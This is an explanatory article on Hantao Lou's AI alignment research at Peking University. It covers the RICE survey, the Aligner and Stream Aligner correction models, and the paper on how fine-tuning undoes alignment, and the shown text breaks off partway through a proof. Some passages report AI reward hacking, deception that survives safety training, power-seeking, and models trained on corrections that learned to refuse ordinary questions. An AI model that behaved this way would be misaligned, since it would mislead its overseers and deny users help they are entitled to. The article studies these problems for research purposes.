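# Hantao Lou's research on AI alignment at Peking University

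## Lou, the PKU-Alignment team and the 2023 survey of AI alignment

Hantao Lou is a student researcher from Peking University in Beijing who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. He has published since 2023 with colleagues in PKU-Alignment, a university team led by the reinforcement-learning researcher Yaodong Yang. His first paper was a long survey of the field. Later papers present small models that correct the answers of larger models, experiments on how easily further training undoes alignment, and tools for training and interpreting models that handle images as well as text.

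According to his CV, Lou studied for a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence at Yuanpei College from 2022 to 2026 and began research in Yang's laboratory in 2023. He belonged to the Tong Class. Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence set up this programme with Yuanpei College to train researchers in general AI, according to the university's admissions brochure, *北京大学通用人工智能实验班(北大“通班”)2023年招生简章* (2023). In the summer of 2024 he worked remotely under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger in MATS, a mentoring programme, according to his MATS profile, *Hantao Lou*. Lou's homepage, which still listed him as an undergraduate in June 2026, includes scalable alignment methods and interpretability among his interests.

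Yang's team works on theory and on models that companies and institutes release. According to his Berggruen Institute profile, Yang had a leading role in aligning the large language models Baichuan2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI. The Peking University International S&T Innovation Center credits the team with BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and Safe RLHF, a training method that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate goals. It also lists the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard among the team's achievements, although the team's own survey attributes that standard to Askell and colleagues, who published it in 2021.

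The team also produced a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. According to its abstract on the *Jiayi Zhou* page of the ACL Anthology, it has 265,000 question-answer pairs, labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference judgements. For some of these judgements, annotators rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for others they weighed the two against each other in a single verdict. Neither dataset is on Lou's publication list.

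His six main papers are these:

| Paper | Year | Lou's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey | 2023 | fifth, after four joint first authors |
| Aligner | 2024 | third, after two joint first authors |
| Language Models Resist Alignment | 2024 | seventh |
| Align-Anything | 2024 | joint first, with four others |
| Stream Aligner | 2025 | first |
| SAE-V | 2025 | joint first, with Changye Li |

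Five of the six papers appear in Lou's *Selected Publications*, and the bibliography site csauthors.net lists the sixth, the elasticity paper "Language Models Resist Alignment", on its page *Hantao Lou*. All six have coauthors. Neither his homepage nor his GitHub profile contains a statement on AI risk or policy. The survey takes positions on both, but it has about two dozen authors and doesn't show which sentences Lou wrote or how strongly he held the views in them.

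### How training on preferences works

All of these papers assume a standard sequence of training steps. To illustrate, suppose a user asks a language model whether bleach and vinegar together make a good bathroom cleaner. Answer A is that they do, and that the mixture is stronger than either liquid alone. Answer B is that nobody should mix them, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge body of data. A model with no other training continues the question the way similar text tends to continue. The result could be Answer B, but it could also be a bad household tip or three more questions like those on a forum page, because the training objective doesn't specifically reward being safe or even answering.

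Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains this model further on example answers. Someone writes Answer B, and the training makes the model more likely to produce those words after that question. But good examples are expensive, and people are often better at judging an answer than at writing one. Preference data make use of this by recording which of several answers to the same question a person (or another model) judged better. Here the record would contain the question, both answers and the judgment that B is better.

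Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such verdicts into training in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring B to A depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

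If the reward model scores B at 2 and A at 0, it predicts that about 88% of judges would choose B. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual verdict. If a judge chose B, this penalty is about 0.13. It would be about 2.13 if the scores were reversed.

The language model then writes answers of its own, and reinforcement learning adjusts it toward answers with high scores. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that score well without being good. In their account of the method, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, the survey of which Lou is fifth author, therefore give an objective with two brakes:

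$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre-training text}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The $\eta$ term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well, so that it keeps what it learned in pre-training.

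Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, showed that a model's own probabilities already imply a reward: how much likelier the model has become to give an answer than the reference model it started from. DPO puts that quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains on the verdicts directly:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}\right)$$

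Before training, the two models are identical and the formula gives 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of B and halving that of A raises the result only to about 0.53, so training keeps increasing the probability of B relative to A.

Comparisons show which option won but not by how much, a weakness that matters for any result reported as a win rate. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Casper and colleagues, in which one action always yields a value of 1 and another yields 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest. The first action wins 60% of the comparisons, but the second is worth four times as much on average.

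### The survey's scheme

The survey defines alignment as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". Ji and colleagues acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted and call their broad one an explicit choice. The words "and values" matter because a model that helps a criminal exactly as asked is still in line with someone's intentions. Ji and colleagues accept that one might call such a model aligned with its user. They put this kind of misuse at the boundary of alignment, within the wider field of AI safety.

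*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* breaks the goal of alignment into four properties, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that a system keeps to the right objective in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate attack. A model that gives one answer in ordinary use but another when the user wraps the question in a role-play is not robust. Interpretability means that people can understand the system's reasoning and that the system does not conceal it. Controllability means that people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down. Ethicality means that the system respects moral and social norms, including fairness between groups.

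*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* describes robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as intermediate objectives in no particular order. Without a ranking, the list does not settle what a system should do when two of them conflict. For example, if an overseer tells a system to do something most people would call wrong, controllability favors obeying and ethicality favors refusing.

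The survey then divides alignment work into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training, and it has two parts. The first, learning from feedback, includes SFT and RLHF as well as the unsolved problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can give good feedback on work they can no longer judge for themselves. The second, learning under distribution shift, concerns whether good behaviour in training persists in conditions the training did not include. Backward alignment covers checking whether the training worked and limiting the damage if it did not. It consists of assurance (safety evaluations, attacks by friendly testers, interpretability tools) and governance by states, companies and outside auditors.

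A cycle joins the two halves. Developers start from alignment requirements, by which the survey means a concrete specification of which forms of the four properties they want, in which settings, and how they will measure them. Training produces a system that is supposed to meet the requirements. Developers then evaluate and monitor the system, and use the results to revise the requirements for the next round of training. In the bleach example, testers who discovered the role-play trick would add role-play to the specification, and the developers would train again. The survey stresses that the backward half runs before, during and after training, and continues once the system is in use.

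Ji and colleagues offer this division as an improvement on an older one between outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment asks whether the goal that designers specify matches what they want, and inner alignment asks whether the system pursues the specified goal. Critics had complained that people understood these terms differently. Ji and colleagues match learning from feedback approximately to the outer problem and distribution shift approximately to the inner one, and say that their own division names the work people do on each. That seems fair. Papers are easier to sort into the survey's categories, and most of Lou's later work falls plainly on the forward side. But the categories describe research activity and don't explain why systems go wrong. For that, the survey relies on other people's ideas.

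### Causes of misalignment and severe risks

The survey's explanation relies mainly on two mechanisms. One is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The survey's example is an AI that must prove or refute mathematical statements for a human judge. If the judge only marks each proof as good or bad, and clever false proofs sometimes fool the judge, training rewards persuasiveness as well as soundness. More detailed feedback would help separate the two.

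The other mechanism, goal misgeneralization, can occur even when the feedback contains no errors. A system that follows people's real intentions and one that seeks their approval by any means may behave identically during training, so nothing in the training data distinguishes them. They behave differently only later, in a situation where deceiving someone would win approval.

The survey then turns to dangers that were partly hypothetical in 2023. It lists features that make a system more useful but also more dangerous if it is misaligned, such as knowledge of its own situation, long-range goals and access to websites and other resources. It acknowledges that some of these remain speculative. It also describes harmful behaviours, including power-seeking and deception, and warns that the worst outcomes include existential risk.

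The evidence for these behaviours varies a lot in strength. For power-seeking, the survey cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that optimal policies tend to seek power in certain idealised decision problems, but this is weak evidence of what a trained language model will do. It also cites Perez and colleagues, who found that language models often suggested power-seeking behaviour when prompted, and that RLHF strengthened this tendency. This evidence is more relevant because it comes from language models, though the models only suggested actions and did not take them. For deception, the survey's most vivid example is a simulation in which digital organisms evolved to distinguish the test environment from the normal one and slowed their reproduction during tests.

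Better evidence came in 2024, when Hubinger, Lou's mentor at MATS, and colleagues found that SFT, RLHF and adversarial training all failed to remove certain deceptive behaviours from language models. The survey's May 2024 version includes this result and warns of a misleading sense of safety. It also reports a prevailing view that publishing models did not pose significant risks "at present", along with the objection that anyone can fine-tune a published model for harmful ends. Both the prevailing view and the survey's catalogue of methods describe the field as it stood around 2023.

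### Versions, use and criticism

The survey appeared as a preprint in October 2023. An early abstract, still on Lou's homepage, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The May 2024 abstract drops the quotation and says only that risks from misalignment grow with capability. The body of the paper still discusses existential risk, so only the presentation seems to have changed. The author list changed too. Yingshan Lei is thanked for comments in the May 2024 version but appears as an author in Lou's publication list.

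Four of Lou's co-authors on the survey later wrote a Chinese-language paper on the subject without Lou, *对齐的理论、技术与评估(Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers have mostly used the survey for its vocabulary, and those who have objected to its scheme also adopted part of it.

One reader commenting on the authors' announcement of *AI Alignment* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, liked the survey, particularly its explanations of scalable oversight, but called it "a grab bag of things". The survey's conclusion similarly describes alignment as a field with a shared goal but no shared method, and it treats this variety as a strength because rival approaches can test one another.

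*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) makes a more specific criticism, about interpretability. It takes up the four RICE properties and describes interpretability as humans interpreting a system's behaviour. It argues that systems should also have internal models of cause and effect, with which they could explain why they expect an action to threaten a particular human value. Its description of interpretability is narrower than that of Ji and colleagues, who already ask for reasoning that is truthful and open to view. The request for causal models is new, however, and it bears on more than interpretability, because a system that cannot foresee what an action will do is poorly placed to judge whether the action is right.

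*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the backward half of the cycle as "passive evaluation" and proposes to turn it into engineering. The paper would keep the learned reward separate from the model, so that one institution could inspect and certify it and another could reuse it, for instance in medicine or law. "Passive" is unfair to the survey, in which developers use evaluation to revise the requirements for the next round. Still, the survey's cycle produces a specification that developers must train into each new model. A reward they could carry over would save some of that work if auditors could check it reliably, but the paper acknowledges that the tools for checking it have yet to be formalised.

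## Aligner and Stream Aligner: small models that correct larger ones, 2024 to 2025

SFT, RLHF and DPO all change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can't change the weights of a model that a company offers only through an online interface, and changing those of a very large model takes a lot of hardware. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) left the large model unchanged and trained a smaller one to edit its answers. Lou was the third of nine authors on the version presented as a talk at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference. The team's later work on elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pre-training behaviour, gives another possible reason to leave a model's weights unchanged.

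### How Aligner works

Aligner learns from triples of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. In one of the paper's examples, a parent was angry after catching a daughter watching YouTube, which the parent had forbidden. The upstream model, meaning the one whose answers Aligner corrects, was Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 ("7B" means seven billion weights). It advised taking away the daughter's tablet privileges. Aligner-7B received both the question and this advice, and wrote a longer answer that acknowledged the parent's anger and suggested a conversation about the rules and a way for the daughter to earn the tablet back.

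To build the training triples, Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to change as little as possible and to leave harmless answers as they were, so Aligner had to learn when to copy an answer as well as how to rewrite one.

The training objective follows from treating the two models as one system. If $\pi_\theta$ is the upstream model and $\mu_\phi$ is Aligner, the probability that the system drafts $y_o$ and then corrects it to $y_c$ is

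$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$$

(Strictly, other drafts could lead to the same correction, so this is the probability of one route to $y_c$.) Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) = -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)$$

Nothing in Aligner's weights $\phi$ affects the last term, so training can ignore it. What remains is the loss:

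$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\right]$$

Suppose a correction has three words, and Aligner gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. If training raises the middle probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input. Ji and colleagues needed to change only one line of a standard training program.

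The team also tried a warm-up, in which Aligner first trains on triples whose "correction" is the original answer, so that it learns to copy before it learns to edit. The idea comes from residual networks, image-recognition models in which each block learns a change to its input instead of a new output. Warm-up improved the results, but the right amount was hard to determine, and the team reports in the February 2024 preprint that it usually skipped this step.

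Aligner needs only the upstream model's text, because that model's weights do not appear in the loss. A user can send a question to GPT-4, pass the question and GPT-4's answer to Aligner, and read the correction. The same Aligner works with any other upstream model without more training.

### What the headline gains measure

Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on 11 upstream models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and eight open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. GPT-4, with human annotators checking its verdicts, compared each original answer with its correction. The results are net win rates:

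$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}} \times 100\%$$

The net win rate is 40% if the correction wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20, but also if it wins 40, loses none and ties 60. Neither result means that the answers became 40% more helpful. The instructions to GPT-4 discouraged ties, so slight preferences were counted as wins or losses.

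Aligner-7B's main result is an average gain of 68.9% in helpfulness across two tests. The gain was 82.5% for empathy in replies to emotional messages and 55.2% for "reasoning", which the team measured with a dataset for summarising dialogues. On the two safety datasets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the average gains were 21.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness, although the conference abstract of *Aligner* gives 22.8% for harmlessness.

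The February preprint, which used only the safety datasets, reported 18% for helpfulness and 23% for harmlessness. So most of the rise from 18% to 68.9% comes from the change of tests, and very little from improvements to Aligner. Training on similar prompts may also have raised the empathy result, since the team drew 4,300 training prompts and 1,300 test prompts from the same collection of dialogues.

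The safety datasets consist largely of questions that a model should not simply answer, which affects what "helpful" means there. When someone asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 declined in one short sentence. Aligner-13B also declined, but added a warning about minors and consent and suggested attending local events. A judge told to ignore safety could easily prefer the longer refusal, though it is no more useful to the person asking. In the preprint, helpfulness rose far more for Claude 2 (63.9%) than for GPT-4 (17.5%), and Aligner more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's very short answers.

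But length can't explain all of Aligner's gains, since it shortened the answers of the three Llama 2 chat models by about a quarter. On AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for following instructions, adding Aligner-2B to GPT-4 Turbo raised the length-adjusted score from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above GPT-4o's 57.5%. These scores are win rates against a fixed reference model, so they aren't comparable with the net win rates above.

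A more awkward problem is that GPT-4 was used both to train Aligner and to evaluate it. An Aligner that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well even if people did not share them. To check, Ji and colleagues ran a double-blind comparison with human judges for Aligner-2B on four upstream models. The human results were within four percentage points of GPT-4's on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which is good evidence that the gains do not just reflect GPT-4's preferences.

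### Aligner against the alternatives

An obvious alternative is to ask the upstream model to improve its own answer. Ji and colleagues tried this in two ways, with a revision prompt from Anthropic's Constitutional AI method and with self-critique. The net win rates over the original answers were:

| Upstream model | Measure | Revision prompt | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
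| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | 5.0% | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | 7.7% | −11.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |

Aligner scores higher in most of these rows, but GPT-4 improved the helpfulness of its own answers more than Aligner did. That exception matters more now than in 2024 because GPT-4, Claude 2 and the Llama 2 models all date from 2023 and are several generations old. If stronger models are better at revising their own work, as GPT-4's row suggests, a fixed 7B corrector will help them less. It could still be useful for harmlessness, where it beat both kinds of self-revision on GPT-4.

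Results in other subjects were similar. Aligner-7B raised scores on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, by an average of 5.8%, but it raised GPT-4's score by only 0.11%. A small model can improve the tone and safety of a much larger model's answers, but it can't easily fix mathematics that it couldn't do itself.

The comparison with training methods is more favourable, though it used only one weak upstream model. The team compared the original Alpaca-7B plus an Aligner with versions of Alpaca-7B fine-tuned using SFT, RLHF or DPO. On the team's own correction data, Aligner led RLHF by 24.4% in helpfulness and 21.9% in harmlessness. It led DPO by 49.1% in helpfulness, but was about level with both DPO (0.1%) and SFT in harmlessness. With three other preference datasets, Aligner led RLHF and DPO in every comparison, by 3.4% to 33.3%. In every case, though, only the system with Aligner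 had a second model.

This second model also complicates the claim about efficiency. For a 70B upstream model, Ji and colleagues calculate that DPO needs 11.25 times the training resources of Aligner and that RLHF needs 22.5 times. In their preprint, they gave higher ratios, 16.67 and 30.7, which they based on the number of weights involved in training, assuming that all four models in RLHF are the same size. A 7B Aligner takes the same resources to train whatever the size of the model it corrects, so its advantage grows with the upstream model. For a 7B upstream model, the preprint's ratios are only 1.66 and 5.71.

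These ratios exclude the computation needed to run Aligner, which must process every answer for as long as the system is in service. For a heavily used model, this could eventually outweigh the saving in training. The team found that Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B outperformed Llama2-13B-Chat, but the pair has 14 billion weights in total, slightly more than the model it beat. A stronger result for Aligner is that Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B performed only slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat, a model almost three times the size of the pair.

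Users can also steer Aligner with a prompt, an idea Ji and colleagues credit to one of the conference's reviewers. When the researchers told Aligner to prioritise helpfulness in correcting GPT-4's answers, the new corrections had a net win rate of 21.7% over its usual ones. A similar instruction about harmlessness made almost no difference (0.2%).

### How much to correct

How much Aligner changes an answer depends on the answer's quality. Ji and colleagues looked for the source of this variation inside the network. They recorded its internal activity while it processed copied text and corrected text, then extracted the main direction of the differences between the two sets of activity.

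They then added this direction to the network's activity, or subtracted it, at varying strengths. They measured the effect as the number of edits between each output and the original answer, divided by the original's length. This ratio rose almost linearly with the strength of the intervention ($R^2$ of about 0.93), from plain copying to much heavier rewriting than normal. This is convincing evidence that the direction controls how much Aligner corrects.

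The team also concludes that the early layers determine the degree of correction and the later layers carry it out. The evidence for this is weaker, since it comes from layer-by-layer scans of activity along the direction for only two question-answer pairs. One scan shows strong correction and the other near-copying, and they differ mainly in the early layers. This suggests where the degree of correction is set, but confirming it would require interventions on particular layers across many examples.

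### Corrections as training data

Developers who have the upstream model's weights can also use an Aligner to help train it. The upstream model answers a question, Aligner corrects the answer, and the two versions become a preference pair, with the correction preferred. Developers can train on these pairs with RLHF or DPO and then repeat the process. In ordinary repeated RLHF, the preference data often come from other models or earlier versions, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Corrections of the upstream model's current answers should stay closer to what that model writes.

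Ji and colleagues tried three rounds of this on Alpaca2-7B. The model became more helpful each round, and its safety also improved. Three rounds of ordinary RLHF or DPO also made the model more helpful but left its answers unsafe.

In a related experiment with more mixed results, the team used Aligner's corrections to train models once, including models larger than the Aligner. SFT worked in every case. With corrections from Aligner-13B, a 70B model gained 8.2% in helpfulness and 61.6% in harmlessness. But when Alpaca-7B trained on corrections from Aligner-7B, RLHF cut its helpfulness by 38.9% and DPO by 51.3%, while harmlessness rose by 62.6% and 57.1%, respectively. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to cautious, uninformative answers, and note that refusing is an easy way to raise a safety score. The corrections can evidently teach safety, but a model may learn from them to refuse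 rather than to answer well.

### Stream Aligner: one sentence at a time

An Aligner corrects an answer only after it is complete. If the third line of a calculation is wrong, everything after it is probably wrong too, and the small model must redo the rest without the larger model's help. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) intervenes before the answer is complete. Lou is the first of the paper's four authors.

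The upstream model writes one sentence. Stream Aligner either copies it or rewrites it, and the result goes into the answer so far. The upstream model then continues from this corrected text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends or reaches a maximum length. The loss is almost the same as Aligner's. With $q$ for the question, $p$ for the answer so far, $y^1$ for the next sentence and $y^2$ for its correction, it is

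$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathcal{A}_\theta(y^2 \mid y^1, q, p)\right]$$

One training example asks for the remainder when the base-12 number 1531 is divided by 8. The original sentence converts the number to 2989 in base 10, while the correction works through the powers of 12 and gets 2485. Both numbers leave a remainder of 5, so checking only the final answer would miss the mistake. Such a mistake would usually make the final answer wrong, and a small model that can catch it leaves the remaining work to the larger one.

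The method does not need the upstream model's weights either, but the model must be able to continue a partly written answer, which not every commercial service allows.

Lou and colleagues report that Stream Aligner-2B improved Llama2-70B-chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These are net win rates by the same formula as before, and both come from the seventh round of correction. The full series for the main method, in per cent, is less tidy:

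| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

Stream Aligner's harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven rounds before the one used for the headline result. It was highest in round 7, when helpfulness was already well below its peak. Answers in the first rounds are still short, so their scores may be a poor guide to a finished reply, and in that case the later rounds matter most. By round 10, the gain in helpfulness was 9.9%, less than half the 21.3% that the team reports for the original Aligner, but the gain in harmlessness was much larger, at 22.2% against 7.2%. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall in helpfulness to answers becoming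 too wordy.

They blame the swings on unstable evaluation. Small samples may be part of the reason. Nearly all the harmlessness scores match simple fractions, such as 9/25 for 36.0%, 3/13 for 23.1% and 2/9 for 22.2%. That would be unlikely if each score came from all 700 test questions. If some scores came from only a few dozen comparisons, a jump from −12% to 36% in one round is not very surprising, and the 36% deserves little weight.

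In a variant of the method, Stream Aligner finishes the answer by itself after a set number of rounds. The variant's harmlessness score was negative only in round 4, which was also its best round for helpfulness (54.3%). The team kept the original method because the variant needs more computation and ends up with similar results.

The mathematics results are more solid because each of the 700 problems, taken from MATH, has a known answer. Stream Aligner-8B raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 more problems solved. On the weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct, an 8B corrector added 11.3 points and a 2B corrector added 6.1 in nearly half the time. In a separate comparison on that model, with training data from the same prompts, Stream Aligner raised accuracy by 5.8 points, while DPO raised it by 0.3 and SFT lowered it by 0.5. The data alone therefore probably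 did not produce the improvement.

After 15 rounds, a 70B Stream Aligner improved Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.6 points, almost the same gain as the 8B version. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that the method draws out knowledge the upstream model already has. This interpretation also fits their finding that a 2B Stream Aligner roughly matched a 70B version of the original Aligner. But Llama3-70B-Instruct was one of the models that generated the training corrections, so a corrector of any size may have had little to add.

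Stream Aligner also shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. With Aligner, a user sees nothing until the upstream model has finished its whole answer, and the delay before the first word was ten times as long as with Stream Aligner. Stream Aligner took 0.8 times as long per word as Aligner. It still needs more computation than the upstream model alone, and Lou and colleagues expect such small correctors to struggle with very difficult questions unlike those in their training.

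### Other correctors and a medical version

Researchers outside Peking University also developed separate correction models. *Aligners* (2024) also uses separate correctors, but trains them entirely on data generated by a language model. It adds "inspectors", classifiers that detect misaligned answers and guide a group of correctors. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed *MetaAligner* to correct answers for several objectives at once, and aimed to extend it to objectives absent from its training. A separate corrector is attractive because developers would not have to repeat alignment for every new model.

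Some of Lou's co-authors, but not Lou, later applied Aligner to medicine. In *Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios*, Meng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a 2B corrector on 267,524 anonymised patient records from 21 hospital departments and tested it on eight upstream models. Average helpfulness gains ranged from 27.3% to 41.3% across three medical datasets, and harmlessness rose by 10.9% and 16.6% on the two safety datasets that the Aligner team had used. Honesty barely changed, with a median gain of 1.7% and a gain of only 0.1% for GPT-4.

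Meng and colleagues suggest that the corrector could reduce misdiagnoses and run on a smartphone in a rural clinic. But their scores came from models trained to predict experts' preferences, and they acknowledge that they ran no clinical trials. A fluent correction that introduces a medical error could be worse than the original answer, and preference scores are a poor measure of how often that happens.

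## Language Models Resist Alignment: the claim and its evidence, 2024 to 2025

By 2024, several groups had found that a little further fine-tuning could make a safety-trained model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data contained nothing malicious. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to elasticity, a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pre-training behaviour. They argue that elasticity arises because pre-training used far more data than alignment did.

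Lou was the seventh of ten authors, five of whom shared first authorship. Ji and colleagues presented an early version as a poster at SoLaR, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on socially responsible language modelling. The published version (Ji and colleagues, 2025) won a Best Paper award at ACL, a major conference on language processing. Its experiments give real but limited support to the idea that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their earlier behaviour, but the theorem meant to explain the results contains a mistake.

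### Elasticity, resistance, rebound and inverse alignment

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two parts. Resistance is a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound means that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns towards that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

Inverse alignment means training an aligned model on a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it, so that it behaves almost as it did before alignment. Formally, a model has elasticity if a simple procedure can do this.

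Evidence for elasticity has to show that the model ends near its pre-trained state, and that returning there took much less data than moving away. Showing that safety training wears off is not enough, because a model that turns unsafe after bad fine-tuning may have learned unsafe behaviour that the pre-trained model never had.

### Prediction, compression and springs

The theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/2, an ideal code spends one bit on that word. At a probability of 1/8 it spends three bits. Over a whole text, the code length is

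$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is the pre-training loss in other units. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well, and code length can measure how well the model fits each dataset.

To simplify, Ji and colleagues then write every response as a string of zeros and ones and arrange the strings in a branching tree, with the probability of each response at a leaf. A finite model learns only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model learns more layers. A model trained on several datasets together learns a mixture of them, weighted in proportion to their sizes.

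The theorem has three datasets: a large one for pre-training ($\mathcal{D}_1$), a small one for alignment ($\mathcal{D}_2$) and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning ($\mathcal{D}_3$). Let $k$ be the size of $\mathcal{D}_1$ divided by that of $\mathcal{D}_2$, and $l$ the size of $\mathcal{D}_3$ divided by that of $\mathcal{D}_2$. With $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ for the normalised compression rates on the first two datasets, the claim is

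$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If there is a thousand times more pre-training data than alignment data, adding a little of $\mathcal{D}_3$ should change the fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much. From this the team concludes that fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pre-training.

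"Language Models Resist Alignment" uses the analogy of two springs joined end to end. The same force $F$ pulls on both, so Hooke's law gives $F = k_1 \Delta l_1 = k_2 \Delta l_2$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the stiffnesses and $\Delta l_1$ and $\Delta l_2$ are the extensions. The stiffer spring therefore stretches less. In the analogy, stiffness stands for dataset size and extension for the change in fit, so pre-training, which has the larger dataset, is the stiffer spring.

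The June 2024 version of *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which calls the reversal "unalignment", describes the changes as proportional to the sizes of the datasets. Later versions describe them as inversely proportional, as the spring analogy requires.

### Checking the theorem

One problem with the theorem's setup is that it treats the model as trained on all three datasets in a single mixture, where order makes no difference. Developers pre-train, then align, then fine-tune, and the most recent data can have an influence far out of proportion to its volume. A few hundred examples mixed into trillions of words would change almost nothing, but they can change a model's behaviour a great deal when they come at the end of training, which is the case the theorem is supposed to explain.

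There is also a problem with the signs. An earlier text defines the normalised compression rate as $\log M$ minus the code length, where $M$ is the number of leaves, so a larger value means a shorter code and a better fit. But the text treats a smaller value as better. It also says that both rates rise as $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, which contradicts the paper's own assumptions.

Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ be a leaf's mass in each dataset, meaning its probability relative to the average leaf. The proof takes these masses as independent, each with a mean of 1. Apart from a constant, the code length for dataset $j$ is

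$$L_j = -\mathbb{E}\left[X_j \log \frac{kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3}{k + 1 + l}\right]$$

Its slope when $l$ is close to zero is

$$L_j' = \frac{1}{k+1} - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_j}{kX_1 + X_2}\right]$$

Now multiply the slope for the large dataset by $k$ and add the slope for the small one:

$$kL_1' + L_2' = \frac{k+1}{k+1} - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{kX_1 + X_2}{kX_1 + X_2}\right] = 1 - 1 = 0$$

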